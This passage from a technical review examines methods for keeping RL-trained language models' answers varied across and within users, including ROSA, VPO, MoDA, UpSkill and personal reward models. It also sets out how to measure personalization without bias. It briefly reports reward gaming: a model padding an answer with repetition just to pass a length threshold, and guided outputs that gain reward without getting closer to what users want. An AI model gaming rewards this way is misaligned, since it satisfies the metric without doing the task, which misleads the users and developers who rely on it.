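where the sum covers those k reward functions and k is as large as possible without making any p_i zero or negative. For two groups of 60% and 40% and two samples, this gives exactly a 60/40 split. For groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, the result depends heavily on the number of samples:

| Samples per set | Answer for the 60% group | Answer for the 30% group | Answer for the 10% group |
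|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 8 | 41% | 35% | 24% |

With two samples, the smallest group's answer disappears, and with eight it appears more than twice as often as it would in proportion to the group's size. Choosing the number of samples therefore partly means choosing how to treat minorities. The number also affects how easily training reaches the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest using fewer than 2m samples, because a very large set usually contains every good answer already and so provides little signal for changing the policy.

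### The cost in average reward

According to GX-Chen and colleagues, ROSA obtains this variety without sacrificing expected reward. This holds in their theorem, where every mixture of the good answers has the same average reward, but not in general. If 60% of users want coffee and 40% want something else, the 60/40 mixture suits a random user 52% of the time, the same as a random draw between two policies, while always suggesting coffee suits 60%. However, when the model makes two suggestions, the mixture raises the chance that at least one suits the user from 60% to 76%.

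The same trade-off is clearer when there is a compromise answer. Suppose half of users value coffee at 1 and tea at 0, the other half value tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and everyone values water at 0.6. At a low β, training on the average reward or with max-min aggregation gives nearly everyone water. The optimum for ROSA with two samples is 40% coffee, 40% tea and 20% water, which is 1.52 bits of variety. A single answer drawn from this mix is worth 0.52 on average, less than the 0.6 from water, but the better of two answers is worth 0.76 on average.

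ROSA therefore suits a system that shows people several answers or lets them ask again. The compromise may well be better for someone who reads only one answer.

### Experiments with a language model

GX-Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. They used four equally likely reward functions. Each gave a reward of 1 only if the answer was correct and its length fell within that function's range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. During training, they sampled eight answers per problem and used a KL coefficient of 0.001.

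Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while the ROSA model produced answers in all four length ranges. The ROSA model's overall pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, was as high as with ordinary training. This is direct evidence that the objective can keep several output modes in a real language model.

But the modes were not necessarily useful. In a published example, the model answers the same question about complex numbers once in 196 characters and once in 4,245. The long answer repeats a calculation four times between general remarks about complex numbers, and ends shortly after passing the 4,000-character threshold. The model had learned to satisfy the length reward, but the extra text barely improves the explanation.

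A second experiment used variety as protection against mistaken rewards. Each mathematics problem had eight judges, of which six, three or one had the correct answer, and the model received no information about which. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training. It also outperformed two cautious ways of combining the judges' scores, taking the lowest score and subtracting the standard deviation from the average. Models trained with ROSA also had a higher pass@k on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition not included in their training.

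### Where the reward functions come from

ROSA needs a distribution over reward functions, which a single reward model can't supply. If a reward model gives coffee and tea the same score, we can't tell from the score whether they satisfy different people or are two wordings of the same suggestion. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the length rules and set up the judges themselves instead of using rewards learned from different people's preferences.

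A developer could get these rewards from the designs in earlier sections, using one reward model per group, a pairwise-calibrated ensemble, or a user-conditioned reward model with z drawn from its prior. Unlike in max-min training, adding a constant to all of one group's rewards would be harmless, because the constant cancels out of the credit for each answer. The scale of each group's rewards still matters. With two samples and two equally large groups, doubling the tea drinkers' rewards raises the best policy's share of tea from 50% to 67%.

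The reward functions also have to differ. If a user-conditioned reward model undergoes posterior collapse, every draw of z gives the same reward function, and ROSA then trains for the best of n answers under one reward.

### Putting the alternatives in one response

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, use almost the same objective but have the model write three answers in a single response. In Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), each answer receives a list of scores r(y), for example for reaching a maze's exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava. Training draws random weights w that add up to one and rewards the whole response with

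E_w [max_{y in set} w·r(y)]

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this is ROSA's objective with a particular distribution of reward functions. In practice, though, each answer in VPO can depend on the previous ones, while ROSA samples its answers independently. ROSA can also credit each answer separately, whereas VPO gives the whole response one reward.

The theoretical guarantee also differs. If the set has room for every answer that is uniquely best under some weighting, the optimal set contains all of them. But the policy can be optimal while writing the same set every time. In that case its output has zero entropy, though the user still sees several options in each response, as with a slate.

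Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also tested whether random weights help when the model writes one answer at a time. The table gives the average distance between the score lists of sampled answers on four tasks: mazes, questions that require several documents (MuSiQue), chains of clues (EUREQA) and calls to software tools (ToolRL).

| Training | Maze | MuSiQue | EUREQA | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
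| GRPO, fixed weights | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.119 | 0.044 |
| GRPO, random weights | 0.090 | 0.061 | 0.105 | 0.064 |
| Best of several samples, fixed weights | 0.671 | 0.175 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| Three answers per response, fixed weights | 0.187 | 0.814 | 0.526 | 0.308 |
| VPO | 1.006 | 0.587 | 0.512 | 1.297 |

Random weights alone barely changed variety, as expected from the algebra. Combining random weights with sets made a large difference on mazes and tool calls. On the other two tasks, writing three answers per response produced at least as much variety with fixed weights as with random ones. However, this measure also counts the difference between a good answer and a failed one as variety, and VPO's best score among 30 answers was higher on all four tasks.

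Variety from training also isn't always better than the variety a model had to begin with. On the mazes, the untrained model's best of 30 answers scored 0.714 on average, compared with 0.593 for VPO and 0.432 for GRPO. With only three answers, VPO scored 0.512 and the untrained model 0.341.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also tried the conditional alternative on the mazes, writing the weights into the prompt. The resulting policy scored 0.205 with either the standard weights or random ones, and its best of six answers was no better than its best of three. It lost both kinds of variety because it ignored its condition and had collapsed to one kind of answer.

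VPO did less well in the test closest to ordinary preference training, which used UltraFeedback prompts. Its best answers were no better than those from training on a single score. The five quality scores nearly always rose and fell together, and a method that covers different rewards can gain little when those rewards rank answers the same way.

### Role tokens and a reward for being different

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, which conditions the policy on numbered roles instead of users. The system prompt contains only a phrase such as "You are role 3", and the roles have no assigned meaning. For each training prompt, the model writes one answer in each of six roles. Apart from penalties for excessive length, switching language and formatting faults, an answer's reward is

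λ_q·quality + λ_d·gate·distance

The distance is (1 − s)/2, where s is the cosine similarity between the answer's embedding and that of the nearest answer from another role. Using the nearest answer prevents one outlier from making five near-identical answers look varied. The gate is 1 if a reward model scores the answer above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a poor answer gets no reward for being different. The threshold for each prompt depends on the scores of five answers from the original model.

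MoDA was compared with two other training methods that reward variety. DivPO is a version of DPO that prefers rare, good answers to common, poor ones, and DARLING uses reinforcement learning on the product of quality and diversity. All started from Qwen3-8B, here without step-by-step reasoning. The first two columns describe ten answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and the last is the average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks:

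| Model | Average distance in meaning | Effective number of answers | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.132 | 1.83 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, same training data | 0.203 | 2.33 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 2.86 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 4.40 | 73.2% |

The benchmark accuracy comes from running MoDA without a role, so it doesn't measure the quality of the varied answers. Results on other tests were mixed. With step-by-step reasoning, MoDA raised the effective number of answers to creative prompts from 2.67 to 7.63, but their quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. When asked to propose follow-up research papers, MoDA without reasoning gave proposals that were only slightly more varied than the original model's and less varied than DivPO's.

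The experiments with parts of MoDA removed show how much the roles contribute. These models had a shorter training run, which is presumably why MoDA's distance is lower here:

| Version | Average distance in meaning | Accuracy when using roles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with six roles, no training | 0.145 | 56.6% |
| Six roles, quality reward only | 0.131 | 61.8% |
| Six roles, diversity reward only | 0.993 | 10.7% |
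| One role for every answer, full reward | 0.239 | 69.9% |
| Six roles, full reward | 0.257 | 71.6% |

Without the diversity reward, the roles barely raised the diversity score above the original model's 0.132. With the full reward, one role produced about 86% of the gain from six. Most of the variety therefore came from rewarding different answers rather than from conditioning on roles. The quality gate mattered just as much, because rewarding diversity alone produced very different answers that were nearly always wrong.

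### Variety within a condition and across conditions

MoDA's diversity reward compares each answer only with answers from other roles, so a policy in which every role always gave its own fixed answer could earn the full reward. With six roles, such a policy would have up to log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, of variety between roles and none within them. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the original model. Six fixed answers could supply at most six shades, so answers must also have varied within roles, though the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

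Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, deliberately reduce it. They put a strategy number z in the prompt and, besides the reward for a correct answer, add a reward based on

log π(y|z) − log π̄(y)

where π̄ is the average of the policies for all N strategies. The average of this reward is the mutual information I(Y;Z), which equals H(Y) − H(Y|Z). Training therefore favors answers that differ between strategies but stay the same within each one. The true mutual information can't exceed log₂ N bits, but the version used in training can. It averages over the strategies afresh at every token, so it keeps rewarding distinctive wording after the first few words have already revealed the strategy.

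On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this raised pass@k by 3.4% for Qwen 2.5-7B and by about 3% for Llama 3.1-8B, without lowering single-attempt accuracy. A third, smaller model got worse results. Low variety within each strategy is harmless here because the system tries a different strategy on each attempt. If each z represented a user instead of a strategy, each user would get the same kind of answer every time.

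ROSA's policy, by contrast, isn't conditioned on the user, so every user gets the same distribution of answers. The theorem guarantees variety among the answers any one user can get, but much of that variety may consist of answers that only other people want.

A developer could combine the two by using ROSA within each user's conditional policy, with reward functions drawn from the system's estimate of that user's preferences. None of these papers tests this, but the formula for unequal rewards suggests how it would behave. If a new user is 70% likely to be a coffee drinker and otherwise a tea drinker, the best policy with two samples recommends coffee 70% of the time. If the user's later choices raise that probability to 95%, the share of coffee recommendations also rises to 95%. A user known to enjoy both drinks equally would need a separate reward function for each, because under a single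 reward that scores them the same, ROSA doesn't favor recommending both over recommending only one.

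## What experiments show about variety under user-conditioned rewards

ROSA and MoDA made language models' answers more varied, but with hand-made rewards or arbitrary role numbers instead of rewards learned from different users. Nobody seems to have published measurements of variety both within and between users for policies trained on users' own learned rewards. Many researchers in this area test only how accurate the reward model is, not whether it changes what the language model writes.

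### Whether a better reward changes the text

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reward-guided decoding because training a separate policy for every user is too expensive for a large service. This method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the reward during generation. At each step, the system takes the most likely next tokens, adds λ times the reward to the log-probability of each, and picks the token with the highest total. λ sets how much the reward counts.

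Their benchmark, Pref-LaMP, compares the output with something the user really wrote. Each prompt contains the abstract of a research paper, and the preferred answer is the title that its author chose. The rejected answer is the title of another paper with a similar abstract. The reward models learned from 485 researchers and then adapted to 126 new ones, with about 49 comparisons each. Rezk and colleagues scored the generated titles by ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in words with the real title on a scale from 0 to 100. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the results included these:

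| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization or guidance | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Random examples of the user's choices in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples of the user's choices in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The shared reward model and LoRe differ by almost 20 points in accuracy, but the titles generated with them scored the same. Titles generated with PReF, whose accuracy was barely better than guessing, scored within 0.2 points of those. All three scores are also within about half a point of the score without a reward. The simplest explanation is that the guidance hardly changed the titles, in which case two users with different rewards would often have received much the same title. This is only an inference, because Rezk and colleagues didn't compare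 titles across users.

Higher reward accuracy didn't reliably help either. A version of LoRe with a different training schedule also reached 85.0% accuracy, but its titles averaged 41.1, with large differences between training runs. Across all methods, the rank correlation between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative at every model size.

Part of the problem may be that the rejected title in each of the benchmark's comparisons belongs to another paper, so a reward model can often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract, without any information about the author. This probably explains how a shared reward model reached 85% accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reward accuracy can mislead than that personal rewards are useless.

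A user's history can change a model's text when examples from it are included in the prompt. Prompting with retrieved examples scored 2.9 points higher than the best reward-guided method, though some of that gain may come from the vocabulary of similar papers rather than the author's style. The advantage appeared only with models of at least 3 billion parameters. With smaller models, the best reward-guided methods scored about 1.5 points higher.

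Rezk and colleagues also used each reward model to score the titles it had guided against unguided ones. The shared model scored its guided titles higher 99.9% of the time. GenARM, a shared reward model designed to score text token by token, did so 99.8% of the time, although its guided titles were slightly less like the real titles than the unguided ones were. A policy can evidently receive much more reward without its output getting any closer to what the user would write.

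Some results are more encouraging. On Reddit summaries, where users differed in a simple matter of style, LoRe's guided scores ranked the preferred summary higher 81% of the time, compared with 62% to 65% for the language model alone. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports win rates for PReF about 10% higher than for ordinary RLHF on PRISM and over 25% higher on another dataset. Rezk and colleagues had to modify PReF to score a single unfinished answer, which may have weakened it.

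These results may not carry over to trained policies, because a reward model that scores whole answers accurately may be inaccurate on partial ones. The decoding method also picks the top-scoring token every time, so each user can get only one title per abstract, and variety within users is zero whatever the reward model has learned.

### Where personal rewards help, and what they cost

A personal reward can help only where people disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets that differ widely in how much users disagree. The users are simulated in P-SOUPS, which takes its opposed preferences from *Personalized Soups*, and in PersonalLLM. Real people judged the summaries in TL;DR.

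| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | How often each user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

When users strongly disagreed, the methods differed in accuracy by as much as 36%. On TL;DR, where the majority's choice suits each person more than 80% of the time, nearly all the methods did about equally well. We should also expect outputs to vary more between users when their preferences differ more. If everyone wants the same answer to a prompt, a good personalized model should give everyone that answer, so a low I(Y;Z) on such prompts doesn't mean the model has failed.

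One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A shared reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, but one trained only on this user's data succeeded. The most accurate method overall, which learns an embedding for each user alongside a shared model, captured them only partly. Learning from other users' choices improved accuracy by up to 6% over separate reward models, but it seems to have pulled predictions for the most unusual user toward everyone else's preferences. The method with the best average accuracy may therefore lose some of the variety between users that personalization is meant to preserve.

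Dong and colleagues also took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well and fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences. On the two simulated datasets, it got better at predicting those preferences but lost up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning, a drop they call the personalization tax. On TL;DR it hardly changed. They didn't train policies on these rewards, but if someone did, different users might get answers that differ in soundness as well as taste, and I(Y;Z) would measure both as variety.

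### Preferences that the candidate answers hide

The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues shows that candidate answers may often hide disagreement among people. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts, and the researchers placed the choices on two scales from research on global values. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to self-expression. People's choices covered every combination of these values. In English, all 21 models gave almost exclusively secular, self-expressive answers, but only 41% of people's preference scores fell in that region.

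Drawing more answers from the same models adds little variety. Only 15% of sets of four independently sampled answers contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that emphasized security. If the rate were the same for every prompt and model, about 4% of individual answers would be traditional. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, didn't reliably widen the range of values either.

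Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values in a single response raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. To test whether it improves learning, they steered Llama models toward each of the four values, using examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. The fine-tuned models beat the original about as often as chance with independently sampled candidates, but won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the more diverse ones. The same GPT-4o-based judge labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the win rates may be inflated, but this applies to both kinds of candidates.

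This is good evidence that training can make models answer differently for people with different values. It also suggests that some disappointing results for personal rewards may be due to problems with the data. But Zhang and colleagues measured win rates, not how varied each trained model's answers were.

The Community Alignment dataset was collected with the same sampling method. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median person made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. A developer can therefore use the dataset to learn individual preferences and to see how much people disagree about the same answers.

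### The nearest measurements

Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, came closest to measuring both kinds of variety. They gave Gemma 4 31B open-ended questions from the Infinity-Chat collection and sampled 50 answers to each. In some conditions, the prompt included one of five personas (short descriptions of a person), and they sampled ten answers per persona. They report the average similarity of the answers and a "separation" score, which is the average distance between answers from different personas minus the average distance between answers from the same persona.

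If both figures use the same cosine measure and the average covers every pair of answers, we can calculate the two distances separately. Fifty answers form 1,225 pairs, and 225 of those pairs share a persona.

| Prompt | Average similarity | Separation | Distance within a persona | Distance between personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.946 | – | 0.054 | – |
| Random personas | 0.864 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.148 |
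| Evolved personas | 0.798 | 0.126 | 0.099 | 0.225 |

An algorithm had repeatedly rewritten the "evolved" personas to make them unlike one another. By this calculation, conditioning on a persona increased variety both between personas and within each one. The algebra predicts sharpening under strong personal rewards, but that prediction doesn't apply here because Moon and colleagues left the model's parameters unchanged, so no reward was pushing each persona toward a favourite answer. The evolved personas also don't represent a population, since the algorithm chose them for being unusual.

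In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight trained models write three self-introductions for each of 1,144 personas. They calculated the share of the variation in seven linguistic features that came from differences between personas rather than between the three texts for one persona. This share, the intra-class correlation, resembles I(Y;Z)/H(Y) but uses variances instead of entropies. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.51.

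Fine-tuning models to role-play different people lowered the share of variation in their writing that the persona explained, from 0.33 to 0.28 for a Llama model and from 0.34 to 0.23 for Qwen3-32B. For a related Qwen model that had also gone through reinforcement learning, the share was 0.22. The share may have fallen because the personas became more alike or because each persona's texts became more varied.

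After fine-tuning, the Llama model chose the middle of five options on a personality questionnaire 83.7% of the time, and the effective number of options across personas fell from 3.36 to 1.36. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely widened the range of answers from any of the models. This fits the earlier point that adding users doesn't raise the maximum variety between them.

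A policy can also fail to adapt to what users tell it. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a policy trained with GRPO to find out users' preferences asked eight people with different preferences the same three questions in the same order. It had no information about them before the first question, but it could have used their replies to choose the other two.

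Other researchers measure one quantity at a time. *From Personal to Collective* (2025) clusters the texts generated for one user and calculates the entropy of the clusters. Those texts respond to different prompts, so a model that gave one fixed answer to each prompt could still score high.

*Action-On-Item Preference Flow* (2026) describes EGISES and PerSEval, two measures for personalized summaries. They compare how much the generated summaries differ between users with how much the summaries those users wanted differ. This shows whether the differences match what users wanted, which I(Y;Z) can't show. But with only one summary per user, random differences between samples from the same policy would look like some personalization.

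### A test that would measure both

Community Alignment has enough comparisons per person for a direct test with real preferences:

1. Train a user-conditioned reward model and a shared one on the same comparisons, and keep some of each person's choices for testing.
2. Train policies on both rewards at several values of β, and record how far each policy moves from the reference model.
3. For several hundred prompts, sample many answers for each of 20 users from the conditional policy, and the same number from the shared policy.
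4. Pool all the answers to a prompt, hide where they came from, and group them by meaning.
5. Calculate H(Y|Z) and I(Y;Z) for each prompt and average them over the prompts.
6. Repeat the calculation with the user labels shuffled.

The grouping step has a precedent. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sampled 20 answers to each of 256 prompts and used a language model to find answers with the same meaning. After PPO training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 11.9 distinct answers on average. Pooling the answers before grouping them ensures that the same definition of "distinct" applies to every policy. Repeating the analysis with a coarser and a finer grouping would be wise, since Qiu and colleagues found that different measures of similarity give very different results.

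The comparison should be between policies with equal KL divergence from the reference model, because equal values of β can push them by very different amounts. For the conditional policies, the relevant figure is the average over users, which has two parts:

Σ_z w_z KL(π(·|z) ‖ π_ref) = KL(π̄ ‖ π_ref) + I(Y;Z)

Here I(Y;Z) refers to full answers, before any grouping. In the earlier example with four answers and two groups, the conditional policies at β = 0.37 have an average divergence of 0.64 bits from the reference. Of this, 0.58 bits is variety between users, and the remaining 0.06 bits is the population mixture's divergence from the reference. The shared policy with the same average divergence moves the whole population 0.64 bits from the reference. Conditioning preserves variety if, at equal divergence, the conditional policies keep as much variety within users as the shared policy and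 also differ between users. If they keep less variety within users, conditioning has sharpened each user's policy.

Experimenters should also find out whether people like the answers. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator who didn't know the user preferred the unpersonalized answer 62.5% of the time, and one who saw the user's profile still preferred it 54.8% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't know the user will therefore undervalue personalization, so it would be better to ask the users themselves.

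### Why the user labels need shuffling

Small samples make answers seem to differ between users even when the underlying policy is the same. Suppose the reward model ignores the user variable, so that all 20 users share one policy, which spreads its answers evenly over ten classes. The true variety between users is then zero. But a sample of 20 answers for one user has a 12% chance of missing any given class, and it will contain too many answers from some other classes. Each user's sample therefore looks as if it came from a separate policy with less variety than the real one.

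With M users, n answers for each and C classes of answer, the plain estimate of I(Y;Z), which treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, is too high by about

(M − 1)(C − 1) / (2Mn·ln 2) bits

This comes from a standard result about tables of counts. With M users, n answers per user and C classes, if the labels make no difference, 2Mn times the estimate (in natural-log units) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with mean (M − 1)(C − 1). For 20 users, 20 answers each and ten classes, the mean estimate is therefore 171/(800 × 0.693), or about 0.31 bits, though the exact figure for ten equally common classes is nearer 0.36. That is about a third of the 0.97 bits for two completely separate groups of 60% and 40%.

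The estimate of total variety is almost unaffected, so this false variety between users lowers the estimate of H(Y|Z) by nearly the same amount. A developer would wrongly conclude that the model personalizes its answers and that each user's answers have become narrower.

More prompts make the average more precise but do not reduce its systematic error, and going from 20 users to 200 raises that error slightly, to 0.32 bits. Collecting more answers per user does reduce it. With 100 answers each, the formula gives an error of 0.06 bits. Open-ended prompts may need even more answers, because with 30 equally common classes and 20 answers per user, the error is about 1.1 bits.

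The error also grows with the variety of a policy's answers, and is about 0.03 bits if only two classes of answer ever appear. A varied policy would therefore look more personalized than a collapsed one even if both ignored the user, which is a serious problem for an experiment that compares policies at different values of β.

To measure the error directly, we shuffle all 400 answers to a prompt into random batches of 20, recalculate I(Y;Z), and repeat this many times. If the real labels don't give a higher value than the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that the model treats users differently.

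However, subtracting the shuffled average isn't an exact correction. If each of ten answers always goes to the same two users, the plain estimate is 3.32 bits, which is correct because these users' answers have no random variation. The shuffled data would still give about 0.36 bits, so subtracting it would leave only 2.96. It is safer to report both the plain estimate and the shuffled average, and to sample enough answers to make the shuffled average small.

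### The limits of simulated users

Simulated users would make this test much cheaper, and many published results already come from them. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used set. Each of its users scores answers with a randomly weighted sum of ten existing reward models. Zollo and colleagues also had a reward model judge answers on behalf of described personas, which produced much less disagreement. One of the eight candidate answers won an outright majority on close to 90% of prompts with personas, but on only about half with the weighted users. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users closely resemble real people.

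Reward factorization assumes that each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared scores. The simulated users are built this way, so they fit the central assumption of methods such as LoRe perfectly, which real people may not. The number of users can also overstate how much they differ. At the most extreme setting that Zollo and colleagues analysed, most users put nearly all their weight on one of ten reward models, so a thousand users are close to being ten types. If each type always received a single answer, variety between users could be little more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

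The biggest problem in measuring variety within users is that simulated users are too consistent. Dong and colleagues point out that simulated users with fixed scores always make the same choice, and they doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A simulated user of this kind loses nothing when a policy gives them only their top-scoring answer. Experiments with these users can therefore show that a policy has collapsed, but not that anyone minds. Real people may well mind, given how often those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed their choices.

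Language models that play personas have a different flaw, which is exaggeration. In Xiao and colleagues' personality test, the models that followed their instructions most faithfully also exaggerated the traits they were given. Personas with a high level of a trait scored more than 6 standard deviations above those with a low level, whereas psychologists call a difference of 2 huge. A test that used these personas as its users could greatly overstate how much real users' answers would differ.

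Tests on single prompts also leave out the effect of conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that people see a model's answers one at a time, in a conversation where each reply depends on what they have just written. *UXBench Pro* found that a stored profile adds less once the conversation reveals what the user wants. Experimenters could have real users ask for another suggestion, then check whether the new answer differs from the last one and whether the user likes it.
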